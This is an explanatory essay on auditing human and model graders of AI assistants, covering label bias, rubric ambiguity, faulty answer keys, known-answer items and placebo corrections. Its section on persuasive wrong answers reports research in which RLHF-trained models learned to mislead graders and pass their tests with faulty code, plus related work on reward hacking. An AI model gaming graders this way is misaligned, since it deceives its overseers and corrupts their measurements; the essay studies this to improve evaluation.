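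Other studies found that authorship labels had little or no effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, the AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, while the human-written advice averaged 3.64 and 3.52. The overall effect of the label (p = 0.038) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01, and it was smaller than the difference between the AI-written and human-written advice. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. With about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

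The company therefore has to measure the effect of labels on its own graders. It cannot take a figure from published research, especially as these experiments compared human with AI authorship, not two versions of an assistant. The test will miss any cause of the graders' preference that the auditor does not vary. If graders favour B because its replies are shorter, swapping the names will not reveal it.

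An auditor can test for a style preference by changing the style and keeping the meaning. In the study of similarity ratings, researchers tried something close to this with three pairs of responses that differed in content. They added headers, bullet points, bold or italic text, and stock openings and closings to both responses in each pair. Graders rated the edited pairs lower than ordinary low-similarity pairs for similarity of meaning, but the same or higher for overall similarity. Shared formatting seems to have made different answers look more alike. Three pairs are very few, and a stricter test would have compared each pair with its own unedited version.

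Independent adjudication is the slowest of the five tests but uses real items. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software by operating a computer, a second reviewer annotated 32 records of agents' work without seeing the first reviewer's new annotations. Adjudication of the 110 entries on which they differed changed the primary annotation in 17. The paper discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some calibration examples, which makes the review less independent.

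Adjudication overturned about 15% of the disputed entries. This rate could be low because the first reviewer was usually right or because the adjudication favoured the existing rating. Hiding which rating came first would help separate these explanations. The company should also count the overturned ratings separately for A and B.

### A statistical model of grading

Auditors can also look for faults in the ratings graders have already given. *Skewed Score*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2025, proposes a statistical model for this. The paper is mainly about language-model graders, but the same equations work for human graders.

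The model assumes that each response has a position, φ, on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into the scores on the form, so a response between the third and fourth cutpoints gets a 4. For a cutpoint c_j,

log-odds(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

The distances between cutpoints can differ, because the step from 5 to 6 on a rubric may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. Combining the terms that the paper introduces one at a time gives

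φ = average + item + system + grader + (grader × system) + (grader × item)

Each term accounts for a different reason why scores vary:

- **Item:** some questions get higher scores than others, whoever answers and whoever grades.
- **System:** one system gets higher scores than the other across all graders.
- **Grader:** one person gives lower scores to everything. This is grader severity.
- **Grader × system:** one person favours a particular system more than the other graders do. This is differential bias.
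- **Grader × item:** graders disagree about a particular question, perhaps because the rubric does not cover it clearly.

A small version with percentages shows how the terms separate. Suppose the company's two graders recorded "gave in" at these rates:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 38% (76 of 200) | 30% (60 of 200) | 8 points |
| Grader 2 | 42% (84 of 200) | 14% (28 of 200) | 28 points |
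| Both | 40% | 22% | 18 points |

The average of the four rates is 31%. Since the graders divided the questions at random, the differences between items should roughly even out, which leaves

rate = 31 ± 3 (grader) ± 9 (system) ± 5 (grader × system)

Grader 1 says "gave in" 3 points more often than average, and Grader 2 says it 3 points less often. This difference in severity cancels out of the comparison here. The system term adds 9 points for A and subtracts 9 for B, which produces the 18-point gap. The last term is −5 for Grader 1 with A and Grader 2 with B, and +5 for the other two combinations. For example, Grader 2's rate for B is 31 − 3 − 9 − 5 = 14. Without the last term, both graders would report an 18-point gap.

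Estimating differential bias takes a lot of data. Grader 2's gap is 20 points larger than Grader 1's, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 32.5. That interval is twice as wide as the one for the overall gap between the assistants, so the company would need four times as many ratings to measure the difference between its graders with the same precision.

The model also cannot detect bias that both graders share. If both had reported 40% for A and 22% for B, the grader × system term would be zero and the model would show no differential bias, even though the answer key puts the true gap at 8 points. The system term would absorb the shared bias. Even when the graders differ, as in the example above, the model does not show which of them is right. The company can find out by entering the answer key's results as if they came from a third grader. The key's gap matches Grader 1's, so on this evidence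 Grader 2 is the one to retrain. In *Skewed Score*, a human expert provides this reference point for the language-model graders.

The model is especially useful for explaining poor agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's severity from the model's predictions. The graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, not about which responses were better. The paper uses only simulated data, so its examples show what the method can recover when its assumptions hold, not how biased real graders are.

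A simpler calculation works when several graders score the same responses. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) checks whether language-model graders favour their own answers by taking one grader's score for each response, subtracting the average score from a set of other graders, and averaging the results. For the company, the average difference across all conversations would measure a person's severity. The average for A minus the average for B would measure differential bias relative to the other graders, but it would also miss biases that the graders share.

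### Testing the rubric

Sometimes every grader is careful and the rubric is at fault. An ambiguous criterion often shows up as low agreement on that criterion alone. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), people tagged errors in descriptions of video clips and later tagged some of them again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for phrases that sounded like English and 0.63 for actions attributed to the wrong character, but only 0.19 for missing names. Only a third of the "missing name" tags from the first round reappeared in the second. The annotators could clearly apply some categories consistently, so retraining them on the whole rubric would waste time. A better start would be to write down when a description has to name a character. (There were only 26 of these tags, so the figure is rough.)

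The reviewers in *CUA-SWE* always agreed on whether an agent had observed the relevant behaviour of the program at any point, but agreed less about the stages of its work, such as diagnosis. Many of the disagreements were about whether to record a stage as "not observed" or "unknown". The paper therefore treats the stage labels as exploratory.

#### Items with more than one defensible rating

A grader may also understand the rubric perfectly and still find two ratings reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single person can see the case for both ratings. Most rating forms hide it because graders have to pick one.

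Suppose a user disputes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the assistant replies, "You may well be right, though most sources say Canberra." Of 100 graders, 40 think only "gave in" is correct, 30 think only "held firm" is correct, and 30 think either would do. If the last 30 split evenly when forced to choose, 55% of the graders will record "gave in". If they all give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and record "held firm", the figure will be 40%. If they all record "gave in", it will be 70%.

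This makes it easy for prejudice to affect the ratings. Graders who give B the benefit of the doubt but not A could produce a 30-point gap between identical replies without recording any rating they consider wrong.

More data of the same kind will not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that investigators can infer what graders considered reasonable from their forced choices only if the rubric tells graders how to handle every such case. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion would produce the same forced choices.

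They also examined how this affects the choice of a language-model grader, using 11 rating tasks and eight models. On one task involving toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came second to last. When the researchers instead compared the sets of ratings that people and models would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. However, the human raters had made only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other ratings people would have accepted. They did this under a range of assumptions, which affected the size of the problem.

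Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Add an option such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.
- If that is impossible, let graders select every rating they consider defensible.
- If the forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
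- If forced choices are all there is, compare the full distribution of ratings instead of the majority answer.

The easiest change for the company is to add a defined "unclear" option. A preference for B would then be less likely to go unnoticed in the doubtful cases, and the company would learn how many doubtful cases there were.

#### Criteria that collapse into one impression

A rubric with five criteria may provide little more information than a rubric with one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which language-model graders compare answers to 500 difficult questions. The graders had instructions to give separate scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and not to mix these criteria. Averaged across four graders, the correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93.

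High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, because a good model may be good at everything. That explanation is less convincing for completeness and conciseness, which should conflict at least some of the time. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores greatly but preserved the ranking of the models, so asking for all the scores at once was not the only cause of the problem.

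Another fault was that the graders' five scores did not fully explain their overall verdicts. If graders follow the rubric, the scores should largely predict the verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, they left about 90%. Investigators could run the same check on people by asking them for an overall rating alongside the separate ones.

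A small study suggests that people can merge criteria too. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited sycophancy in Google's Gemini models and had five people score 73 of the responses. They rated flattery and false agreement on one scale, and whether the model refused or complied with the request on another. A model can refuse a request and still flatter the user. When a user asked for support in claiming that a home office took up 90% of the house, one model declined to endorse the claim but warmly praised "the spirit of your protest". Keough counts this as a sycophantic refusal.

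The five human raters barely separated sycophancy from compliance. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the main language-model grader on the same responses. The raters also agreed with each other much more about whether a response passed or failed (average kappa 0.58, excluding one pair for whom it was undefined) than about how sycophantic it was on the five-point scale (0.21).

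Keough warns against giving this panel much weight. He was one of the five raters, and three of the five were members of his family. They did not know which model had written each response, but they were not blind to the study's hypotheses. He treats their ratings as a consistency check and "not as independent ground truth". The 73 responses were also unusual because he chose them from cases where the language-model grader's repeated votes had differed. Three other language-model graders did separate the two scales, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.41 on a larger sample, but this shows only that such models apply the rubric similarly. Keough leaves open whether people should separate the qualities.

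Raters do not always merge separate criteria. In the study of similarity ratings, people gave the specially formatted pairs high marks for similar form and low marks for similar meaning. They had separate instructions and worked examples for each quality, which may have helped. The company could test its own rubric with four versions of a reply, in which the assistant either holds firm or gives in, and does so either warmly or coldly. If the "gave in" ratings rise with warmth when the assistant's position stays the same, graders are confusing warmth with giving in.

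Keough's audit also shows the value of counting how often graders use each point on a scale. His rubric described points 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4. Across four language-model graders, only 0.8% to 3.3% of the sycophancy votes fell on the two undescribed points. In practice the graders were using a three-point scale, which could not register small differences between systems.

#### Sensitivity to wording

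Auditors can test whether a criterion's wording affects the result by randomly assigning graders to different wordings. One group might record whether the assistant "gave in to pressure", and the other whether it "abandoned its original answer although the user offered no new evidence". If the second wording lowers the rates for A and B equally, the comparison between them still holds. If the gap between A and B is 18 points under the first wording and 10 under the second, the company's conclusion depends on how the criterion is worded.

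With 400 conversations per version under each wording, that change of 8 points would have an interval of roughly 9 points either side, so it could be due to chance. The company can get a more precise estimate by having both groups rate the same conversations. It should also read the ones they rate differently, since these may show which habit of A or B the looser phrase covers. The audit cannot establish which wording is right, because that depends on what the company wants to know about its assistants.

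### Graders who recognise the test

The most serious practical objection to known-answer items is that graders may spot them and behave well only on those, as has happened in research on video quality. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, invited 26 online workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious to a new test comparing original clips with degraded ones. The difference was meant to be obvious to anyone who watched the clips.

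The researchers used four sets of known-answer clips. One was the usual set, one swapped the original and degraded clips, and one gave the files random names. In the fourth, they re-encoded the degraded clips to make the files larger than the originals without changing how the clips looked. Fifteen of the 26 workers passed the first three sets and failed the fourth. Those fifteen had apparently been reading the files' technical data instead of judging the picture.

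On a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), workers who had passed the usual known-answer items rated lightly compressed clips −1.92 on average, although the compression should have been invisible. With the disguised items, the average was −0.09. With no known-answer items, it was −1.60, so the usual items were no better than none for these clips.

To fix this, Naderi and Cutler made sure that nothing in the file gave away the answer, and added a second, hidden set of known-answer items. They used the first set to decide whose ratings to keep, and rejected 38.8% of submissions. They didn't use the second set for that decision, so they could use it to test whether the screening had worked. The remaining workers passed the second set 97.5% of the time.

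People who grade conversations may notice clues that an item has a known answer. A reply that an employee wrote to be obviously sycophantic may be more blatant than anything a real assistant produces. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers also recognise and flag known-answer questions when the same few keep reappearing. The company could avoid both problems by taking its known-answer items from real conversations on which several experts agreed and replacing them regularly. It could also check whether graders spend longer on these items than on the rest.

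Other tests are harder to game. In a fixed-content test, each grader sees only one version of a reply, though a grader who knows A's style well may notice that A's reply carries B's name. The statistical model uses only ordinary ratings. For independent adjudication, the auditor can choose the conversations after the graders have finished, so they can't take special care with those conversations.

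## When graders and judgement-free metrics disagree, which is wrong?

In the invented example, B is 18 points firmer than A according to the graders but only 8 points firmer according to the answer key, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is tempting to side with the key. But a gap like this can arise in four ways, and the graders are at fault in only one of them:

| Explanation | How it could produce the company's gap |
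|---|---|
| The graders are biased | They overlook replies in which B politely abandons the correct answer |
| The metric covers only part of the behaviour | A often keeps the correct answer but tells the user that it's all a matter of opinion, which the script cannot detect |
| The key or the test is faulty | The script does not recognise B's "I stand by what I said" as holding firm |
| The two measure different things | Graders rate how easily the user seemed to sway the assistant, while the key records where it ended up |

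If the metric covers only part of the behaviour, the company needs a better metric. If the ratings and the metric measure different things, neither needs fixing, and the company has to decide which one measures what it wants to know. Several explanations can be true at once, because different conversations can go wrong for different reasons.

### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of graders going wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training AI assistants. Developers collect people's ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the assistant to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes answers better or only makes them look better.

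Wen and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a task-specific one, based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for human approval, because it correlated with graders' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the graders' verdicts correlated with one another's (0.63).

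Then 35 freelancers graded the reading answers and 10 students graded the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
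| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on the programming ratings would have reported a 14-point improvement, most of which was not real. With the task-specific reward, graders of the reading answers did worse than chance.

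In programming, there are good reasons to believe the metric. To count as correct, a program had to pass all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. Graders could write and run their own tests, but they wrote only a few. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a grader's tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so graders had to rely more on those few tests.

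The answer key for the reading task is less objective because it relies on human judgement. For each question, three to five people who were independent of the graders and had no time limit chose the correct answer. They were probably better placed to judge than the graders, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes.

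The rise in approval of wrong answers doesn't depend much on the accuracy of the answer key. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that both versions got wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so both versions must have picked the same one, and only the argument for it changed. Even if the key was wrong about some questions, the answers were no more correct than before, yet graders approved them 24 points more often.

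The bias came from the text itself, so blinding the graders did not prevent it. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the graders, depending on the task and reward, so the problem was not limited to a few gullible people. Those who checked programs even spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds on average against 540.

It is less clear how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Training under these conditions can't teach a model to answer correctly, though it can still teach it to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model,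 Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and supplied the full passages, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. The model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result may depend partly on the older model or the way it answered. They found that the original programming training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat that training. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges often lack the full text too.

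The critique is about why the models became misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the graders in that study did have the passage. The human study is therefore still good evidence that blinded graders can approve more wrong answers without noticing, but weak evidence that RLHF usually causes this.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a newer model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) still describes it as the closest earlier result to its own work on invented references. Other studies have tested parts of the argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In its test of marketplace conversations, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading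 people with true statements).

Giving people more time to check may not be enough either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 people assess GPT-4's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could research the answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in them, even the wrong ones. GPT-4 is an old model and had no special training to persuade. The participants struggled because they lacked expertise and had already seen an answer from a system they knew was usually right.

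### Working code that maintainers reject

In METR's March 2026 study, people noticed problems that the metric, the score on SWE-bench Verified, had missed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real coding tasks from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code) for each task, and automated tests check whether it works. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

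They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR took this as the best result that good work could expect from these reviewers, and divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the scaled figure would be

34% / 68% = 50%

On this scale, the reviewers' acceptance rate for the models' work averaged 24 points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points below without the scaling. Even after allowing for their strictness, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

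The division relies on assumptions that are easier to see in a fuller formula. Let q be the share of a model's patches that are truly acceptable, s the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The observed acceptance rate is

a = qs + (1 − q)f

and solving for q gives

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

METR's calculation is the special case in which s is 68% for human and AI patches alike and f is zero. Other values give quite different results when a is 34%:

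| Assumption | True share of acceptable patches |
|---|---|
| Maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones | 50% |
| They accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones | 41% |
| They accept only 50% of good AI patches and no bad ones | 68% |
| They accept all good patches and no bad ones | 34% |

The third row could apply if maintainers recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or disliked the style of AI-written code. METR acknowledges that the maintainers might have guessed the source. The last row would apply if the maintainers were right to reject 32% of the human patches, perhaps because their projects' standards had risen. But they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Many of the rejections were therefore about finishing touches, on which reviewers can reasonably differ.

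The 68% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

The gap remains despite these doubts, and the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help to explain it. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests were incomplete. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In those cases the tests and the maintainers were both right, because the tests checked whether the patch worked, while the maintainers decided whether they would accept it. METR also notes that the models had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would. The need for revisions may partly explain why AI slowed developers down in METR's 2025 trial.

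A metric that leaves something out can distort comparisons between systems as well as overall scores. METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Tests that ignore code quality would therefore make GPT-5 look better against those models than it should, just as a biased grader might.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified also rejects good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the benchmark's other 362 problems had no faults, 16% of the total would be faulty.

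The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a patch that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

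Such tests can favour one model over another. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or problem descriptions, which they had evidently seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A model that was better at programming but had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

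These faults complicate METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests wrongly rejected some good patches, the true gap between test scores and acceptance is smaller. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it had not chosen these patches at random. OpenAI's sample was not typical either, since problems with unfair tests are likely to be the ones that models keep failing.

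OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others are so limited that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named limited tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

Answer keys in physics have similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers from the experts who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the model's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also broadened the key for two other questions because they had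 not fully specified which conventions to use.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find the cause of 308 apparent model errors across six benchmarks:

| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the scoring procedure rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

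The scoring errors mostly came from software that compared formulas by their form. In one problem, the model had to find the tension in a rope around three balls. Its answer, P/(3√6), was equal to the answer key's √6P/18, but the software gave it no marks.

Errors of this kind distorted the comparison between models on PHYBench, the benchmark that contained this problem. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%, but after the corrections they scored 90.2% and 89.9%. The audit concentrated on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so removing the faulty ones could have favoured it. But removing 13 of the 100 questions could have raised its score to 30.5% at most, so nearly all of its rise must have come from the new evaluation procedure, which accepted equivalent formulas.

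It makes sense that faulty answer keys have become more noticeable as models have improved. Suppose a key is wrong about 5 questions in 100. If a model gets 30 of those questions wrong, errors in the key cause only about one in nine of the mismatches between the model's answers and the key. If a better model gets 2 wrong, errors in the key cause about five of the roughly seven mismatches. Investigators who assume the key is right will therefore be wrong more often about strong models than about weak ones.

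### Settling the disagreements

The company can find out what caused its gap by having people read the conversations where its graders' ratings differ from its key. Only 88 of the 800 conversations are in dispute, so it can review them all. An investigator with thousands of disputes could instead draw a random sample for each system and each direction of disagreement.

The review should also include some conversations on which the graders and the key agree, since both can be wrong. Ansari and colleagues audited four benchmarks but checked only answers that the scoring had rejected, so they could not find wrong answers that it had accepted. If the company reviews a random 100 of its 712 undisputed conversations and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the 712, or about 21, have mistakes. Mixing undisputed conversations with disputed ones also keeps the reviewers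 from assuming that every conversation is contentious.

The reviewers should be new people who don't know which version they are reading, how the graders rated it or what the script recorded. *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes such a check of automatic scores for web research, in which reviewers could not see the scores, the reasons for them or the model's name until their own labels were final. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, gives a reason for hiding earlier ratings. Experts saw the system's ratings, some with planted errors, and caught 44% of the errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% in cases where the system was right.

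Adjudicators also need advantages the graders lacked, such as more time, relevant expertise and the means to check facts or run code, or they may fall for the same persuasive replies. Since the stored answer may be wrong, the company could ask them to research the question before they read the conversation. They need a precise definition of the target category, written in advance. For instance, it should state whether an assistant that keeps its answer but apologises for it counts as giving in.

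At least two people should review each conversation. *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a check of answers to reasoning problems, reversed a label only when both readers supported the change, and also calculated the effect of accepting objections from only one reader. The company can do the same. If its adjudicators disagree about 6 of B's conversations, B's rate is uncertain by 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

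Once the verdicts are final, the adjudicators can see the ratings and the script's results and record the cause of each disagreement. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What the adjudicators would mostly find |
|---|---|
| Biased graders | The key is right, and the graders' mistakes favour one version |
| Faulty key or script | The graders are right, and the mistakes come from a wrong stored answer or a wording that the script does not recognise |
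| Metric covers only part of the behaviour | The script recorded the final answer correctly, but the assistant gave in in another way that the company's definition includes |
| Two different measures | The graders and the script are each right by their own standards, and the company's definition does not settle which should count |

The most important disputes are the 40 conversations in which B gave in according to the key but not according to the graders. If the adjudicators side with the key in all the other disputes, A's rate stays at 38%. If they also find that B gave in during 36 of the 40, its total is 80 + 36 = 116, or 29%. B is then 9 points firmer than A, and the graders were wrong. If they find that B gave in during only 8 and wrote things like "I stand by what I said" in the rest, its total is 88, or 22%. The improvement is then 16 points, close to the graders' figure, and the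 script is the main problem.

In that case, the company should correct the script and rerun it on all 800 conversations, not just change the results that the adjudicators reviewed, because the same wording may have caused errors for A too. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of physics research problems, has a similar rule. When an answer conflicts with the reference solution, its scorers check both against the question and then apply their decision to every model.

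The adjudicators may instead find that A often kept the correct answer but apologised so much that graders thought it had given in. If the company's definition covers only the final answer, those ratings are mistakes. If it includes backing down in tone, the key is incomplete. If the definition is unclear about tone, the company should report both how much less often B abandons a correct answer and how much firmer B seems to readers.

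## What a placebo result proves, and whether bias can be subtracted

The company can check its graders' ratings of firmness against an answer key, but it has no key for condescension or warmth. For those ratings, a placebo category may be the only check. The company then needs to know how much it proves to find no difference in the placebo category, and whether it can use any difference it does find to correct its ratings.

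### When the placebo ratings do not differ

Suppose the graders had called the first answer dismissive in 20% of A's conversations and 19% of B's. The difference, B minus A, is −1 point with a standard error of 2.8, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval runs from −6.5 to +4.5, so the company cannot rule out a 5-point bias in B's favour. If the graders had such a bias, a study of this size would give a significant result only about 42% of the time.

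The standard error of the difference is roughly

√[2p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the rate and n is the number of ratings per system. At a rate of 20%, the company needs about 1,000 ratings per system for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, and about 3,200 to reduce the standard error to 1 point. It can manage with fewer if it uses the paired calculation described earlier. For example, if an answer's two ratings differ on only a tenth of the questions, 1,000 questions are enough for a standard error of 1 point.

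However large the sample, nobody can prove that a difference is exactly zero, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out. Investigators can show that it is too small to matter, and the usual method is equivalence testing. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the graders are unbiased, so a small sample helps them pass. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that they are biased by at least a certain margin, and they pass only if the data rule this out. The company would proceed as follows:

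1. Before collecting any ratings, it sets a margin, such as 3 points in either direction.
2. It tests whether the bias could be −3 points or lower, and separately whether it could be +3 points or higher, each at the 5% level.
3. If it can reject both possibilities, it concludes that the bias is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

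With a standard error of 2.8, the 90% interval extends 4.6 points either side of the measured difference, so the graders would fail even if that difference were zero. With a standard error of 1, a difference of −1 gives an interval from −2.6 to +0.6, and they pass. Even with a standard error of 1, unbiased graders would pass only about 82% of the time.

The right margin depends on how bias in the placebo category relates to bias in the target category. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison. If knowing the version affects "gave in" ratings twice as much as "dismissive" ratings, a 3-point margin on the placebo allows a 6-point bias in the target. To limit the target's bias to 3 points, the company would need a placebo margin of 1.5 points and about four times as many ratings.

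A rare placebo category can pass too easily. If graders call only 2% of A's first answers dismissive, graders who favour B can lower its rate by 2 points at most. A 3-point margin would hardly test for that bias, even though 400 ratings per system give the difference in rates a standard error of only about 1 point. Núñez and Matthews note that there is no formal guidance on how common a control outcome should be. For yes/no ratings, a sensible minimum is a rate high enough for the suspected bias to show.

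A placebo category helps only if it shares the target's sources of error. Hunter and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers sent educational text messages during school closures and measured whether students' numeracy improved. To check whether the students had just tried harder, the researchers also set them a question that mainly required effort. Performance on that question did not change substantially, so the researchers concluded that the students had probably become more skilled. That conclusion depends on whether one question could detect the kind of effort that helps with arithmetic, which a larger sample would not show.

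### Subtracting the placebo difference

In the original example, graders did report a placebo difference of −9 points, and a difference of −18 points in the target. It is natural to try subtracting one from the other:

−18 − (−9) = −9 points

This is very close to the answer key's −8. Economists call the calculation a difference-in-differences. They often use it to compare two groups before and after a policy, where the difference between the groups before the policy serves as the placebo result.

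Subtraction is correct only if the bias has the same size and direction in both categories. The causes of bias need not be the same, provided that their total effects are equal. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also means that a correction can work by luck. For example, the biases might have arisen like this:

| Source of bias | Effect on the "gave in" difference | Effect on the "dismissive" difference |
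|---|---|---|
| Expecting B to be better | −6 | −9 |
| Liking the style of B's replies | −4 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −9 |

Each source affects the two categories differently, but the totals differ by only one point. If the company's next version had the same style as B, expectation would be the only source of bias in a comparison between them, and subtraction would remove 9 points to correct a bias of 6.

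Subtraction could also make accurate ratings worse. Suppose the script was at fault and B really was 18 points firmer, as the graders thought. The halo effect described earlier would still produce a 9-point placebo difference. By subtracting it, the company would count only half of a real improvement.

The close match with the key is therefore weak evidence that the biases are equal. If the key is right, the target's bias was 10 points and the placebo's was 9, a ratio of 1.1, but sampling error alone makes any ratio from about 0.5 to 3 plausible. This ratio also comes from a category where the company already has a key and doesn't need the correction.

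Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, suggest using a range of ratios instead of assuming that the biases are equal:

corrected difference = target difference − m × (placebo difference − true placebo effect)

Here m is the bias in the target divided by the bias in the placebo. The true placebo effect allows for a placebo that the treatment slightly affects. For the company it is zero, because the first answers are identical. The corrected differences are then:

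| Ratio of biases (m) | Corrected difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | −18 points |
| 0.5 | −13.5 points |
| 1 | −9 points |
| 1.5 | −4.5 points |
| 2 | 0 points |

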